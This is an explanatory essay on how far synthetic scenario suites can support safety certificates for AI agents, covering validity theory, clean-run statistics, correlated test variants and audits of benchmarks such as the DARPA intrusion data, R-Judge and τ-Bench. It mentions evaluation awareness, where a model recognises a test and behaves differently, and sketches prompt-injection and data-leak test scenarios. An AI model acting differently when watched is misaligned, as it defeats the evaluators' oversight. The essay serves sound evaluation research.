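# How far synthetic scenario suites can be trusted to certify agent safety

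## What a scenario suite is and what a safety certificate claims

A scenario suite is a fixed set of invented tasks and environments in which a developer or an auditor runs an AI agent and counts its unsafe actions. A typical suite has a few dozen to a few hundred scenarios. Caban (2026) observes in *Measurement Without Validity* that scores from these tests are now used to support deployment decisions, safety certifications and claims of regulatory compliance. It is much less clear how well the scores predict what the agent will do in real use.

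An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a shell, a browser or an email account, over many steps. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) adopts the standard definition, in which an agent has a language model for reasoning and planning, a memory, and some means of taking in text, images and tool outputs and of acting on outside systems. Acting changes the safety problem because a filter can catch a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but nobody can recall an email or a bank transfer once the agent has sent it. Each action also alters the files and accounts that the agent reads next, so one mistake can lead to another.

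Developers therefore add safety controls to stop agents from taking unsafe actions. A control can be a filter on the agent's inputs or outputs, a monitor that watches the run, or a rule that a person must approve certain steps. A permission gate is a control that inspects each tool call the agent proposes and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a human. A suite can test an agent with or without its controls.

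### How a suite produces a number

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes a small example of a scenario suite from June 2026. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea ran three agents through 12 routine tasks, such as settling in new employees, processing refunds and booking flights, to test whether the agents leaked sensitive data. Most of the tools were local imitations of real services, filled with invented records, so an agent could send mail or query a database without affecting anything outside the test. A second language model played the user. It had background notes on the scenario and instructions to answer briefly, so the agent had to ask for anything else it needed. The agent reasoned, called a tool, read the result and repeated these steps until it finished or ran out of budget. The software logged every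 step.

A scorer then grades each run. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) find three kinds of scorer in the agent-safety benchmarks they examine: fixed rules, AI judges and checks on the state of the environment. A rule might look for a forbidden tool call. A state check looks at what the run changed, such as whether the folder still exists or the money has moved. An AI judge reads the log and answers questions about it. The two institutes used an AI judge and gave it between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task, worded as factually as they could. For example, they specified "no API keys" in any email rather than nothing sensitive. They preferred an AI judge to matching text patterns, which misses the same secret when it is worded differently. When they reviewed the logs, they still found places where the judge had misread a criterion.

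The last step reduces the answers to a summary number, usually a pass rate. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely on such pass-or-fail proportions, which count a misdirected lunch invitation and a misdirected payroll file as equal failures. The pass rate also depends on which cases are included. An agent that gets stuck before writing an email cannot leak anything in it, so counting that case as a pass could make an incompetent agent look safe. Baek and colleagues therefore mark such criteria "NA", exclude them from the safety percentage and report how often this happens.

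Suppose a vendor sells a permission gate for an office agent that reads mail and shared files, keeps a calendar, sends messages and makes small payments. Its staff write six scenario templates: an outsider asks by email for the payroll file, a shared document contains a hidden instruction, an invoice exceeds the payment limit, a request would delete a team folder, a group invitation would expose a private note, and a support ticket asks for a password. They make ten variants of each by changing names, amounts and wording. They run all 60, and no unsafe action gets through.

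Even setting aside real use, that result could mean several things. The gate may have stopped 60 unsafe attempts. The agent may have declined most of the requests by itself, in which case the gate had little to do and the test provides little evidence about it. Or the gate may block so much that no office could work with it. A buyer would want to see the number of unsafe attempts and the number of legitimate actions refused alongside the result.

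### From the score to the certificate

The vendor wants a certificate, not just a score. A certificate is a statement that a system is safe enough for a named use, and others rely on that statement.

Demand for such statements is growing. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Agents also have their own certification standard, AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies, audits and insures them. Vendors earn the certification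 through quarterly red-teaming, in which testers attack the agent, and a yearly review of operational, legal and technical controls, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body that now shows the mark in its public registry. Bramwell (2026), in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, reported that BlackLine, whose platform runs agents for financial operations, said in November that it had qualified. BSI, the certification body that audits the operational controls, offers on its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* page to help show that agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". A more reserved commentary, *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, treats the scheme as a set of claims that has yet to earn credibility through scrutiny.

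A certificate holds only for an operating range, meaning the users, tools, tasks and conditions it claims to cover. AIUC calls this the "operating envelope". AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, argues that an assessment of the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a particular deployment, with its own prompts, tools and permissions, is under proper control. The invented vendor's certificate would claim roughly that, in ordinary offices, with this agent and these tools, unsafe actions get past the gate less often than some accepted limit. The vendor can conclude this from 60 clean runs only if five things are true.

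1. The scorer is right. No unsafe action slipped past whatever did the counting.
2. The suite measures the kind of safety on the label. If the certificate speaks of "unsafe actions" in general, six templates, half of them about data leaks, are a thin stand-in.
3. The sample is large enough. Even 60 fully independent clean runs are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 5%, and ten rewordings of one template are hardly independent.
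4. The scenarios resemble real use: the mess in real inboxes, the way tired people phrase requests, the attacks that outsiders will actually try.
5. The agent and the gate behave in real use as they did in the test. A model may recognise that it is in a test and act differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Baek and colleagues saw signs of it even in an environment they had taken pains to make realistic.

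Three terms from testing theory apply to this chain. Construct validity is whether a test measures what its name says it measures, so it concerns the label. External validity is whether a result found in the test holds outside it, which covers both resemblance to real use and sameness of behaviour. Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts later performance in real use, usually given as a correlation or a forecast error. It checks the whole chain from outside: someone collects scores for many gates and later compares them with what the gates let through in service. A close match would be good evidence that the chain holds, even if nobody could verify every link. A poor match would show that something had failed, but not where. The vendor has only one gate and one score, so it cannot calculate a correlation. An industry in which every gate scored 60 out of 60 couldn't either, because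 identical scores don't distinguish better gates from worse ones.

The sample and the resemblance are harder to separate than the list suggests. Machine learning researchers usually use a score to infer performance on randomly sampled, previously unseen data, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) stresses that this inference needs supporting conditions to be valid. The vendor's staff made up their scenarios rather than drawing them at random from office life. Testing a thousand more variants would give a more precise failure rate for the kind of scenario those six templates generate, but would leave the failure rate in offices about as uncertain as before.

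Caban proposes that losses of valid signal compound across the stages of a test. If a test keeps 70% of the signal when someone writes the tasks, 80% when a model simulates the users and 75% at the judging stage, at most 42% survives (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42). Caban offers this as a heuristic, not a theorem, and could not estimate a figure for the judging stage in any of five benchmark configurations, so the percentages are best read as an illustration. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a simpler rule. It grades studies on construct validity, external validity and content validity (whether the tasks cover the whole of the subject), and treats a claim as speculative if the evidence for any one of these is insufficient, however strong the others are. The simpler rule seems the better guide for certificates, because flawless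 scoring cannot make up for scenarios that don't resemble the setting where the agent will be used.

### Validity belongs to a use

Testing theorists mostly stopped describing tests themselves as valid some time ago, so asking whether the vendor's suite is "a valid test" leaves out what its scores are supposed to show or be used for. Kane (2013) argues in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* that we validate a proposed interpretation or use of the scores, never the test itself. Kane adds that more ambitious claims need more support, and that good evidence for an interpretation of a score does not by itself justify acting on it. The joint standards of the main American testing bodies, which Shepard (2016) quotes, likewise define validity as the "degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for proposed uses.

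So the same 60 scenarios may be excellent as a weekly check that the latest update has not broken the gate, but poor support for a certificate. Microsoft promotes a tool for a similar purpose to the weekly check. It turns a written policy into test cases, runs them against a live agent and helps developers confirm that protections still work as the agent changes. This kind of check needs only the scorer to be right and the scenarios to stay the same, while the certificate needs all five links.

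Medicine makes the distinction explicitly. A recent study of a test for setting up and docking a surgical robot, *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool*, concludes that the evidence supports using the scores to help trainees improve but does not yet justify using them to accredit anyone. In *Validation of educational assessments*, Cook and Hatala (2016) lay out Kane's scheme for medical simulation as four inferences: from performance to score, from score to the whole test domain, from the test to real life, and from there to a decision. The vendor's five links have no counterpart to the last inference. Cook and Hatala show why it matters with the blood test for prostate-specific antigen, which is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because false alarms lead to needless biopsies and treating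 the cancers it finds often does not help, though it remains useful for following a cancer already diagnosed. Certifying an agent can also have harmful consequences. An office that trusts the gate may drop its human approvals, and a failure rate that was tolerable with a person watching is then no longer tolerable. AIUC accordingly leaves the final decision to the institution that deploys the agent, not to the assessor.

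### Pilots, surgeons and network defenders

Other professions faced this problem long before AI did. Airlines rehearse engine failures in simulators because nobody will stage one with passengers aboard. Hospitals practise rare emergencies on mannequins, and security teams defend mock networks against colleagues who play the attacker. These events are too rare or too harmful to wait for, so examiners simulate them and hope that performance in the simulation carries over to real life. Cook and Hatala call simulated assessments surrogates almost by definition, because people want to know how a clinician will do in real life. Long practice has not settled how well these surrogates work. Cook and Hatala cite a 2013 review that found more than 400 studies evaluating simulation-based assessments in the health professions, with frequent and serious shortcomings in the evidence.

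The comparison is limited, mainly because these fields mostly test people. Testers can routinely copy an agent, restore it to an earlier state and run the same scenario a thousand times, although some outside services may change between runs. An examiner can't do this with a pilot, so a small sample is harder to excuse for an agent. One model may also serve every customer at once, so the same fault can affect them all, whereas different surgeons make different mistakes. A surgeon's skill drifts over time, but an agent can change overnight, leaving its certificate attached to what is in effect a different system with the same name. AIUC lists events that should prompt a fresh assessment, including a new model version, an altered system prompt, another tool and wider permissions.

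Anyone who borrows from these fields also has to separate two questions that are easily confused: whether practice in a simulator makes people better at the real task (transfer of training), and whether a simulator score predicts who will do well at it (predictive validity). A simulator can do one without the other. Suppose three trainee pilots make 30, 20 and 10 bad landings in a hundred, and a simulator course halves each figure. The training worked, but if the simulator gave all three the same mark at the end, the mark is useless to an examiner deciding which of them to license. A simulator could also rank pilots correctly without improving any of them.

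With agents, the same scenarios often serve both uses. The invented vendor may have run its gate on the 60 scenarios every week for months, repairing it after each failure. Those repairs probably improved the gate. But a final run with no failures then partly reflects the repairs, so it is a weaker forecast than the same result on a held-out suite that the vendor neither wrote nor saw.

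## What a clean result can prove: the statistics

The vendor's 60 clean scenarios are too few to rule out a fairly bad gate, even if the scorer never errs, the scenarios are independent random draws from office life, and the gate behaves in offices exactly as it did in the test.

### The limit after n clean trials

Call the true failure rate p: the chance that an unsafe action gets past the gate in a randomly chosen scenario. One scenario comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent scenarios all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would have produced the clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so the upper limit is

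p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 60, the upper limit on the gate's failure rate is 4.9%. The rate itself may be far lower, but 60 scenarios are too few to show that.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is close to 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety staff use it for side effects that no trial participant suffered. Under the rule, a claim that the failure rate is below 1% needs about 300 clean trials, a claim of below 0.1% needs about 3,000, and a claim of below 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000.

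A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is a reasonable standard. If a large customer's agents meet 1,000 risky situations a day, a gate that fails 4.9% of the time lets through 49 unsafe actions a day, while a gate that fails 1 time in 10,000 lets through one every ten days.

The count n also has to match the claim. If the agent itself declined 48 of the 60 requests, only 12 unsafe attempts reached the gate. The limit for agent and gate together is still 4.9%, but the limit for the gate alone is 22%, and a customer who plans to use the gate with a different agent needs the second figure. Scorer errors also raise the limit. If the scorer detects only half of the unsafe actions, the true limit is roughly double the calculated one.

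### How often a bad system passes

A buyer may instead want to know how often a bad gate would pass the test. False certification means passing a system whose true rate of unsafe behaviour is above the accepted limit, and its probability for a clean-sheet test is again (1 − p)^n. Kaur (2026) works through this for sets of harmful prompts given to language models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The same arithmetic applies to agent scenarios, and the column for 60 trials below shows the results for the vendor's suite.

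| True failure rate | 60 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 59% | 12% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 81% | 37% |

*Chance that a system with the given failure rate produces a clean sheet*

A gate that fails once in a hundred scenarios would therefore pass the vendor's test more often than not. At that failure rate, 299 trials are enough to hold false certification below 5%. AdvBench, a widely used public benchmark, has more than enough prompts at 520, and a clean result on it puts an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate. But a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would still get a clean result 59% of the time. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Comparing two systems takes more data than certifying one. To detect a drop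 in failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% reliability, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each system.

Kaur also calculates how much a result should change an observer's belief in two hypotheses, a worse one with failure rate p and a better one with half that rate. The calculation uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under the worse hypothesis divided by its probability under the better one. If 520 prompts produce no failures, the ratio for rates of 1% and 0.5% is about 0.07, so an observer who began at even odds should now give the worse hypothesis a probability of about 7%. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability falls only from 50% to about 44%.

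How much evidence is enough depends on how harmful a mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe system a hundred times worse than a needless delay needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01. That takes 915 clean trials if the worse of the two failure rates being compared is 1%, but more than 92,000 if it is 0.01%.

Kaur uses the same comparison to weigh a clean result against a single failure. With 520 prompts and failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54, which makes it stronger evidence than a clean result. If the lower rate is always half the higher one, the two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.133%. Above that point the clean result is stronger. When the higher rate is 1%, it provides 1.4 times as much evidence, measured in bits (a logarithmic scale).

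A system with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, and one with a 0.5% rate two or three times. A single failure is fewer than either rate predicts, so it favours the lower one. When a rate is compared with half that rate, this happens if the higher rate is above about 0.27%. A clean result outweighs a failure that points the other way only when the higher rate is between 0.133% and 0.27%. Even when a single failure favours the lower rate, it is strong evidence, if reproducible, that the system can do the harmful thing, whereas a clean result is almost no evidence about whether it can.

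### Why attack success is the wrong measure

Kaur shows that the value of a survived attack depends on how much more often the attack beats an unsafe system than an acceptably safe one. Red-teamers often describe their attacks by overall success rate, which doesn't measure this difference, so an attack that beats nearly every system may be a less severe test than it sounds.

Suppose an attack beats unsafe systems 90% of the time and safe systems 10% of the time. An unsafe system survives one attack with probability 0.1 and a safe system with probability 0.9, so a single survival shifts the odds ninefold towards safety. A passive benchmark would need roughly 4,400 clean prompts to do the same at a 0.1% failure rate. If the attack instead beats safe systems 85% of the time, each survival shifts the odds only 1.5-fold, and five survivals together shift them less than one survival of the first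 attack. If both rates are 90%, survival provides no information. These rates are illustrations, not measurements of real attacks.

The vendor could estimate the first rate by attacking a deliberately weakened copy of its gate. The second is harder to estimate, because it requires a gate that people already have reason to consider acceptable. If an expert tries a hundred variations, adapting each to the last response, the vendor must count them as one trial. A second trial must start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

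### Ten versions of one scenario

The vendor's scenarios, ten variants of each of six templates, are not independent either. A gate that blocks one request for the payroll file will probably block the same request with another name in it. Survey statisticians have long dealt with this problem, since people in one household or street tend to give similar answers. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies their correction, which goes back to Leslie Kish's work of 1965, to scores involving language models. With m items in each group and a correlation ρ between outcomes in the same group, the design effect is

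1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size is the number of items divided by the design effect. If the within-template correlation is 0.5, the vendor's design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and its 60 scenarios are equivalent to about 11 independent ones. With a sample size of 11, the formula gives an upper limit of about 24%.

This figure is rough. Kaur advises against the last step because an effective sample is not a count of real trials. Kaur instead recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate drawn from a common distribution. With the same correlation of 0.5, that model gives a limit of about 16%. Both methods give a limit at least three times the 4.9% that the vendor would like to quote.

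Writing more variants barely helps. With 1,000 variants of each template the vendor would have 6,000 scenarios and an effective sample of 12.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and the vendor cannot estimate it from its own clean run. Statisticians estimate the correlation from how failures bunch together in some templates and not in others, and a clean run has no failures to compare. The limit would be 4.9% if the variants were fully independent, and 39% if all ten variants of a template always shared one outcome, since the vendor would then have only six trials. The vendor could narrow that range by running the suite on a weaker gate that does fail, but it would have to assume that failures bunch in the same way for both gates.

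Measured correlations can be much higher than 0.5. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated 6,690 multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance from 118 expert-written rules. They found correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 within a rule and estimated an effective sample size of about 130. The questions test knowledge, not safety, but they were built in a similar way to the vendor's.

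Having the same model repeat a judgement adds even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that, on one set of items, ten ratings of the same item by the same model gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. An auditor who has an AI judge read each log ten times therefore learns little more than from a single reading.

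Published results do not always make clear what was counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful answers to four of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and in one flagged case about half of the samples were bad. Readers can calculate a rate per prompt, but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

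### Why medical examiners use many cases

Examiners in medicine learned to distrust small numbers of cases for a related reason. A candidate who manages a severe asthma attack well may mishandle a drug overdose, and performance on one case only weakly predicts performance on the next. Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka drew attention to this pattern, now known as case specificity, in *Medical Problem Solving* (1978). The result of an examination with two long cases therefore depends heavily on which two cases a candidate gets.

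Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s, turns this into a calculation. It splits the variation in scores into parts: lasting differences between candidates, differences in difficulty between cases, disagreements between judges, and the tendency of particular candidates to do well on particular cases. In the simplest design, where every candidate meets the same n cases, the reliability of the average score is

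reliability = V(candidate) / [V(candidate) + V(candidate × case) / n].

Here V(candidate) is the variance between candidates' long-run averages, and V(candidate × case) is the variance from how well particular candidates suit particular cases, plus leftover error. If the second is three times the first, scores on any two cases correlate at 0.25. Reliability is then 0.25 with one case, 0.57 with four, and 0.80 with 12. Examiners often require 0.80 for important decisions.

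Real examinations give similar numbers. In *Psychometric characteristics of simulation-based assessment in anaesthesia* (2005), Weller and colleagues put 21 trainees through three simulated emergencies and had four judges score the recordings. They estimated that ranking trainees reliably would take 12 to 15 emergencies, and that adding emergencies would help more than adding judges. Extra judges average out disagreements between judges, but they don't correct for the luck of getting a familiar emergency.

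Those figures are for ranking candidates. A certificate depends on an absolute standard, so the theory adds the variance in case difficulty to V(candidate × case), because an easy set of cases raises every candidate's score without making any of them safer. This usually increases the number of cases required.

The number 12 may not hold for agents, whose scores may vary between cases more or less than those of anaesthetists, but the case is still the unit to count. The vendor's six templates are its cases, and the ten variants of each are closer to one asthma patient under ten names than to ten patients. Its budget would be better spent on 60 different situations than on ten versions of six.

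The people who act as patients are another source of variation. León-Ariza, Ríos-Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of simulated participant professional performance in health professional education*, found 52 studies with information on how well these actors performed, but three quarters of them covered this only in passing. In an agent suite, a language model plays the user, and an auditor who never varies that model cannot tell how much the score depends on it.

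### Failures too rare to wait for

Aircraft software engineers ran into the limits of testing decades ago, under far stricter requirements. A common target for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that a program that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t hours without failing, if an observer knows nothing else about it. The observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without a failure before giving even odds of another billion.

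Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate how long it would take to observe a failure in a highly reliable system. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails about once in ten billion hours. A single test unit would need to run for about 1.14 million years to produce one failure, and 10,000 units running in parallel would need about 114 years.

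Repairing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find the frequent faults first, so the remaining faults are rarer and each repair improves the system less. A repair can also introduce a fault, so a clean record from before the repair does not automatically apply after it. The vendor can safely count only the scenarios it ran after its last change to the gate.

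Agents can be tested faster than flight computers because developers can run thousands of copies at once, so 30,000 office scenarios may take only days. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, made the same point about cheaper computing. They added that once the number of runs no longer limits testing, doubts about the test environment and the scorer matter more. They also corrected readers who thought they had claimed a fixed limit on what testing can prove. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence that people are able to collect.

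An agent can also keep trying, which a test of single attempts may not reflect. Some evaluators break a dangerous task into steps, start the agent from a prepared state before each step, and check that it cannot complete that step. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what such results prove about a long series of attempts. In its example, the task has four steps and the agent failed all ten runs at each. The goal is 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the whole task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the results support that claim for up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a single step as one attempt. A more exact computer-assisted calculation raises the limit to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the same results support the claim for only 10 attempts.

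The difference comes from whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Suppose it has a small chance p of passing any step. An agent that starts over after each failure needs four successes in a row, so its chance of finishing within B attempts is roughly B × p^4. An agent that keeps its progress can collect the four successes at any time, so its chance is roughly (B × p)^4 / 24, which grows much faster with B. Many office tasks let an agent keep its progress, since a password obtained on Monday still works on Tuesday. The calculation also assumes that steps are no easier in deployment than from the prepared states, which the test does not check.

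### Letting other evidence carry part of the load

A buyer usually knows something about a gate before testing it, and can use that knowledge to interpret a clean result. If half of 100 gates fail 1% of the time and the other half almost never fail, a 60-scenario test would pass about 27 of the bad gates and nearly all of the good ones. More than a third of the certified gates would then be bad. If only ten of the 100 were bad, about 6% of the certified gates would be bad.

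Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue for doing this formally. In their example, an established X-ray contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, more than ten times the known risk of the old agent. Winkler and colleagues instead start from the belief that the new agent is probably about as risky as the old one, with a 95% chance that its rate is below 0.75%. Combined with the data from the 167 patients, that belief gives a 95% upper limit of 0.11%.

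Most of the improvement comes from the starting belief, not from the patients. Winkler and colleagues show that even priors meant to express ignorance give very different answers when no trial has failed. After ten clean trials, such priors put the upper limit on the failure rate anywhere from almost zero to 24%. Someone must therefore defend the starting belief, and a vendor is poorly placed to do so for its own product. Experience with last year's gate is a reasonable basis for that belief only if this year's gate is similar in the ways that matter, and a new underlying model could make it too different.

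Littlewood and Strigini accept the method but doubt that it can close a large gap between the hours tested and the hours claimed. They find that an observer who can test for only a thousand hours, but wants to expect a million without failure, must essentially believe in the million before the test begins. A developer's record provides limited help. If all n of its previous products succeeded and nothing else is known, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 86% after five. A good record and a clean test together justify more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini do not consider the improvement dramatic.

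Arguments from design can do more if they remove part of the problem from the test. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the example of a required failure rate of one in a billion, which would take about three billion clean runs to show by sampling alone. If formal analysis proves that the program is correct on 99% of the inputs it will meet, testers need to sample only the remaining 1%, and the number of runs falls a hundredfold. The vendor could treat its payment limit this way, because a few lines of ordinary code that reject any transfer above a fixed sum are much easier to verify than a language model's judgement about whether an invoice looks suspicious. But as Littlewood and Strigini point out, a proof covers only a formal description of the system. That description may leave out something about the office.

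The miss rates of two controls can be multiplied only if the controls fail independently. If a gate and a monitor each miss one unsafe action in 100, a vendor might multiply the two figures and claim that together they miss only one in 10,000. Butler and Finelli warn against this, because showing that the controls fail independently requires about as much testing as measuring the combined system directly. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. There is even less reason to assume that two controls built on the same language model fail independently.

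Another option is to add safeguards around the agent so that no single control has to be nearly perfect. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidance for nuclear plants that barred designers from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reliability had to come from separate safety mechanisms. For an office agent, the equivalent might be a bank that holds large payments for a day or a file system that keeps deleted folders.

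### What the arithmetic takes for granted

A suite of unrepresentative scenarios can miss even a large fault. Suppose a gate fails on every long email thread that mixes two languages, and such threads make up 1% of the suite's source material but 30% of one customer's mail. The gate has a better than even chance of passing 60 scenarios drawn from that material without a failure, yet it will fail on 30% of that customer's mail. Kaur makes the general point that, without some assumption linking the test to deployment, a clean result sets no limit on the failure rate in use.

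Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the benchmarks scored about 0.18 for textual similarity to one another, but less than 0.06 for similarity to the real queries. Since those queries came from ordinary users, the comparison cannot show whether the benchmarks resemble what attackers send. Representative testing is possible in some fields. Littlewood and Strigini mention industrial software for which forecasts based on testing held up in later operation. For such testing, the vendor would need records of real office work to sample, either at random or separately for each kind of task.

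The arithmetic also assumes that the system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Evaluation awareness in the model could violate that assumption, and so could an outside attacker. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers an attacker who interferes only after the system is certified. Observations during the test are then identical to those from an unattacked system, so a stricter test alone cannot limit the later harm. Limiting that harm requires either monitoring the system after certification, with the power to withdraw the certificate, or restricting what an attacker can reach.

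## Audits of the suites themselves

An audit tests the suite instead of the agent. Auditors read the scenarios, rerun the scorer, or run the same models through several suites and compare the results. They can show that a score is unsound, but not that a sound score predicts how an agent will behave in real use, because an audit includes no system in real use to compare the score with. Even a perfect scorer would establish only the first of the five links behind the vendor's certificate.

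### The DARPA intrusion tests

An early and well-documented case comes from tests of intrusion detection systems, which watch a network or a computer and raise an alarm at signs of an attack. In 1998 and 1999 Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared systems developed with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Few network administrators wanted anyone to stage attacks on a working network, so the laboratory generated its own traffic. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems without Attacking your Friends* (1999) describes the first test.

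The second test ran on a test bed that imitated a small government site. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues) describes three weeks of training data and two weeks of test data, with more than 200 instances of 58 types of attack on Unix and Windows NT machines. The first and third training weeks contained no attacks, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset* page. Anomaly detectors, which flag departures from the usual pattern, could learn normal traffic from those weeks. Eight sites took part, and false alarms stayed below ten a day. *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations* (Haines, Rossey and Lippmann) calls both the background traffic and the attacks realistic.

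Outsiders had trouble checking that description. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, McHugh (2000) objected that the evaluators had published relatively little about how they validated their test data, and that some of their methods may have biased the results. In *An analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory evaluation data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) compared the simulated traffic with real traffic from a university department's server and found signs of artefacts, patterns produced by the way the laboratory had built the simulation. An anomaly detector could use these artefacts to catch some new attacks while raising artificially few false alarms.

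Suppose, for example, that the machine launching the attacks marks its packets with a harmless setting that no other machine on the test bed uses. A detector that has learned the normal settings will flag every one of those attacks by that setting alone. On a real network, where settings vary, the same detector would miss the attacks or flag a good deal of innocent traffic. Unusually clean background traffic can also make a detector look better than it is. *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* (Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues, 2009) lists a lack of damaged or unusual packets among the data's known artefacts. A detector that treats unusual packets as a sign of attack will raise few false alarms when the innocent traffic contains so few of them.

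Mahoney and Chan proposed mixing real traffic into the simulation. Five anomaly detection algorithms caught fewer attacks in the mixture than in the purely simulated data, but the reasons for the detections were more plausible, which made the lower scores more informative. Brown and colleagues noted in 2009 that researchers still used the purely simulated data widely although its artefacts were known, and they found another oddity, extreme variation over time. All of these audits examined the same family of data, so they do not establish that newer intrusion datasets have the same faults.

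Attacks in an office suite could be just as easy to spot. If every malicious email in the vendor's 60 scenarios comes from a stranger and every legitimate request comes from a colleague, a gate could score 60 out of 60 by checking only whether the sender is in the address book. It would then miss attacks sent from a colleague's compromised account.

### Flaws in the scorer

R-Judge, an agent-safety suite, shows how a scoring formula can go wrong when every individual verdict is right. It gives a model stored logs of agents at work and asks whether each log is safe or unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines precision (the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe logs it catches):

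F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Wang and colleagues calculated that a model answering "unsafe" every time would score an F1 of 0.690 on R-Judge. It would catch every unsafe log, so its recall would be 1, and its precision would be 0.527 because 52.7% of the 571 logs are unsafe. Of the 21 real models they tested, five scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe from unsafe logs to some degree. One of the most discerning models, o3-mini, correctly cleared 97% of the harmless logs but scored only 0.702. On balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe logs, always answering "unsafe" would score 0.5, the same as guessing.

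Other flaws can be found only by reading the logs. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined the airline part of τ-Bench, in which agents handle customer service requests from a simulated passenger under a written company policy. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks that better agents failed more often, since both patterns suggest a fault in the task. They used these to write a grading guide, which AI judges applied to the logs of 13 models. The researchers also checked each question by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were flawed. Nine had expected answers that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

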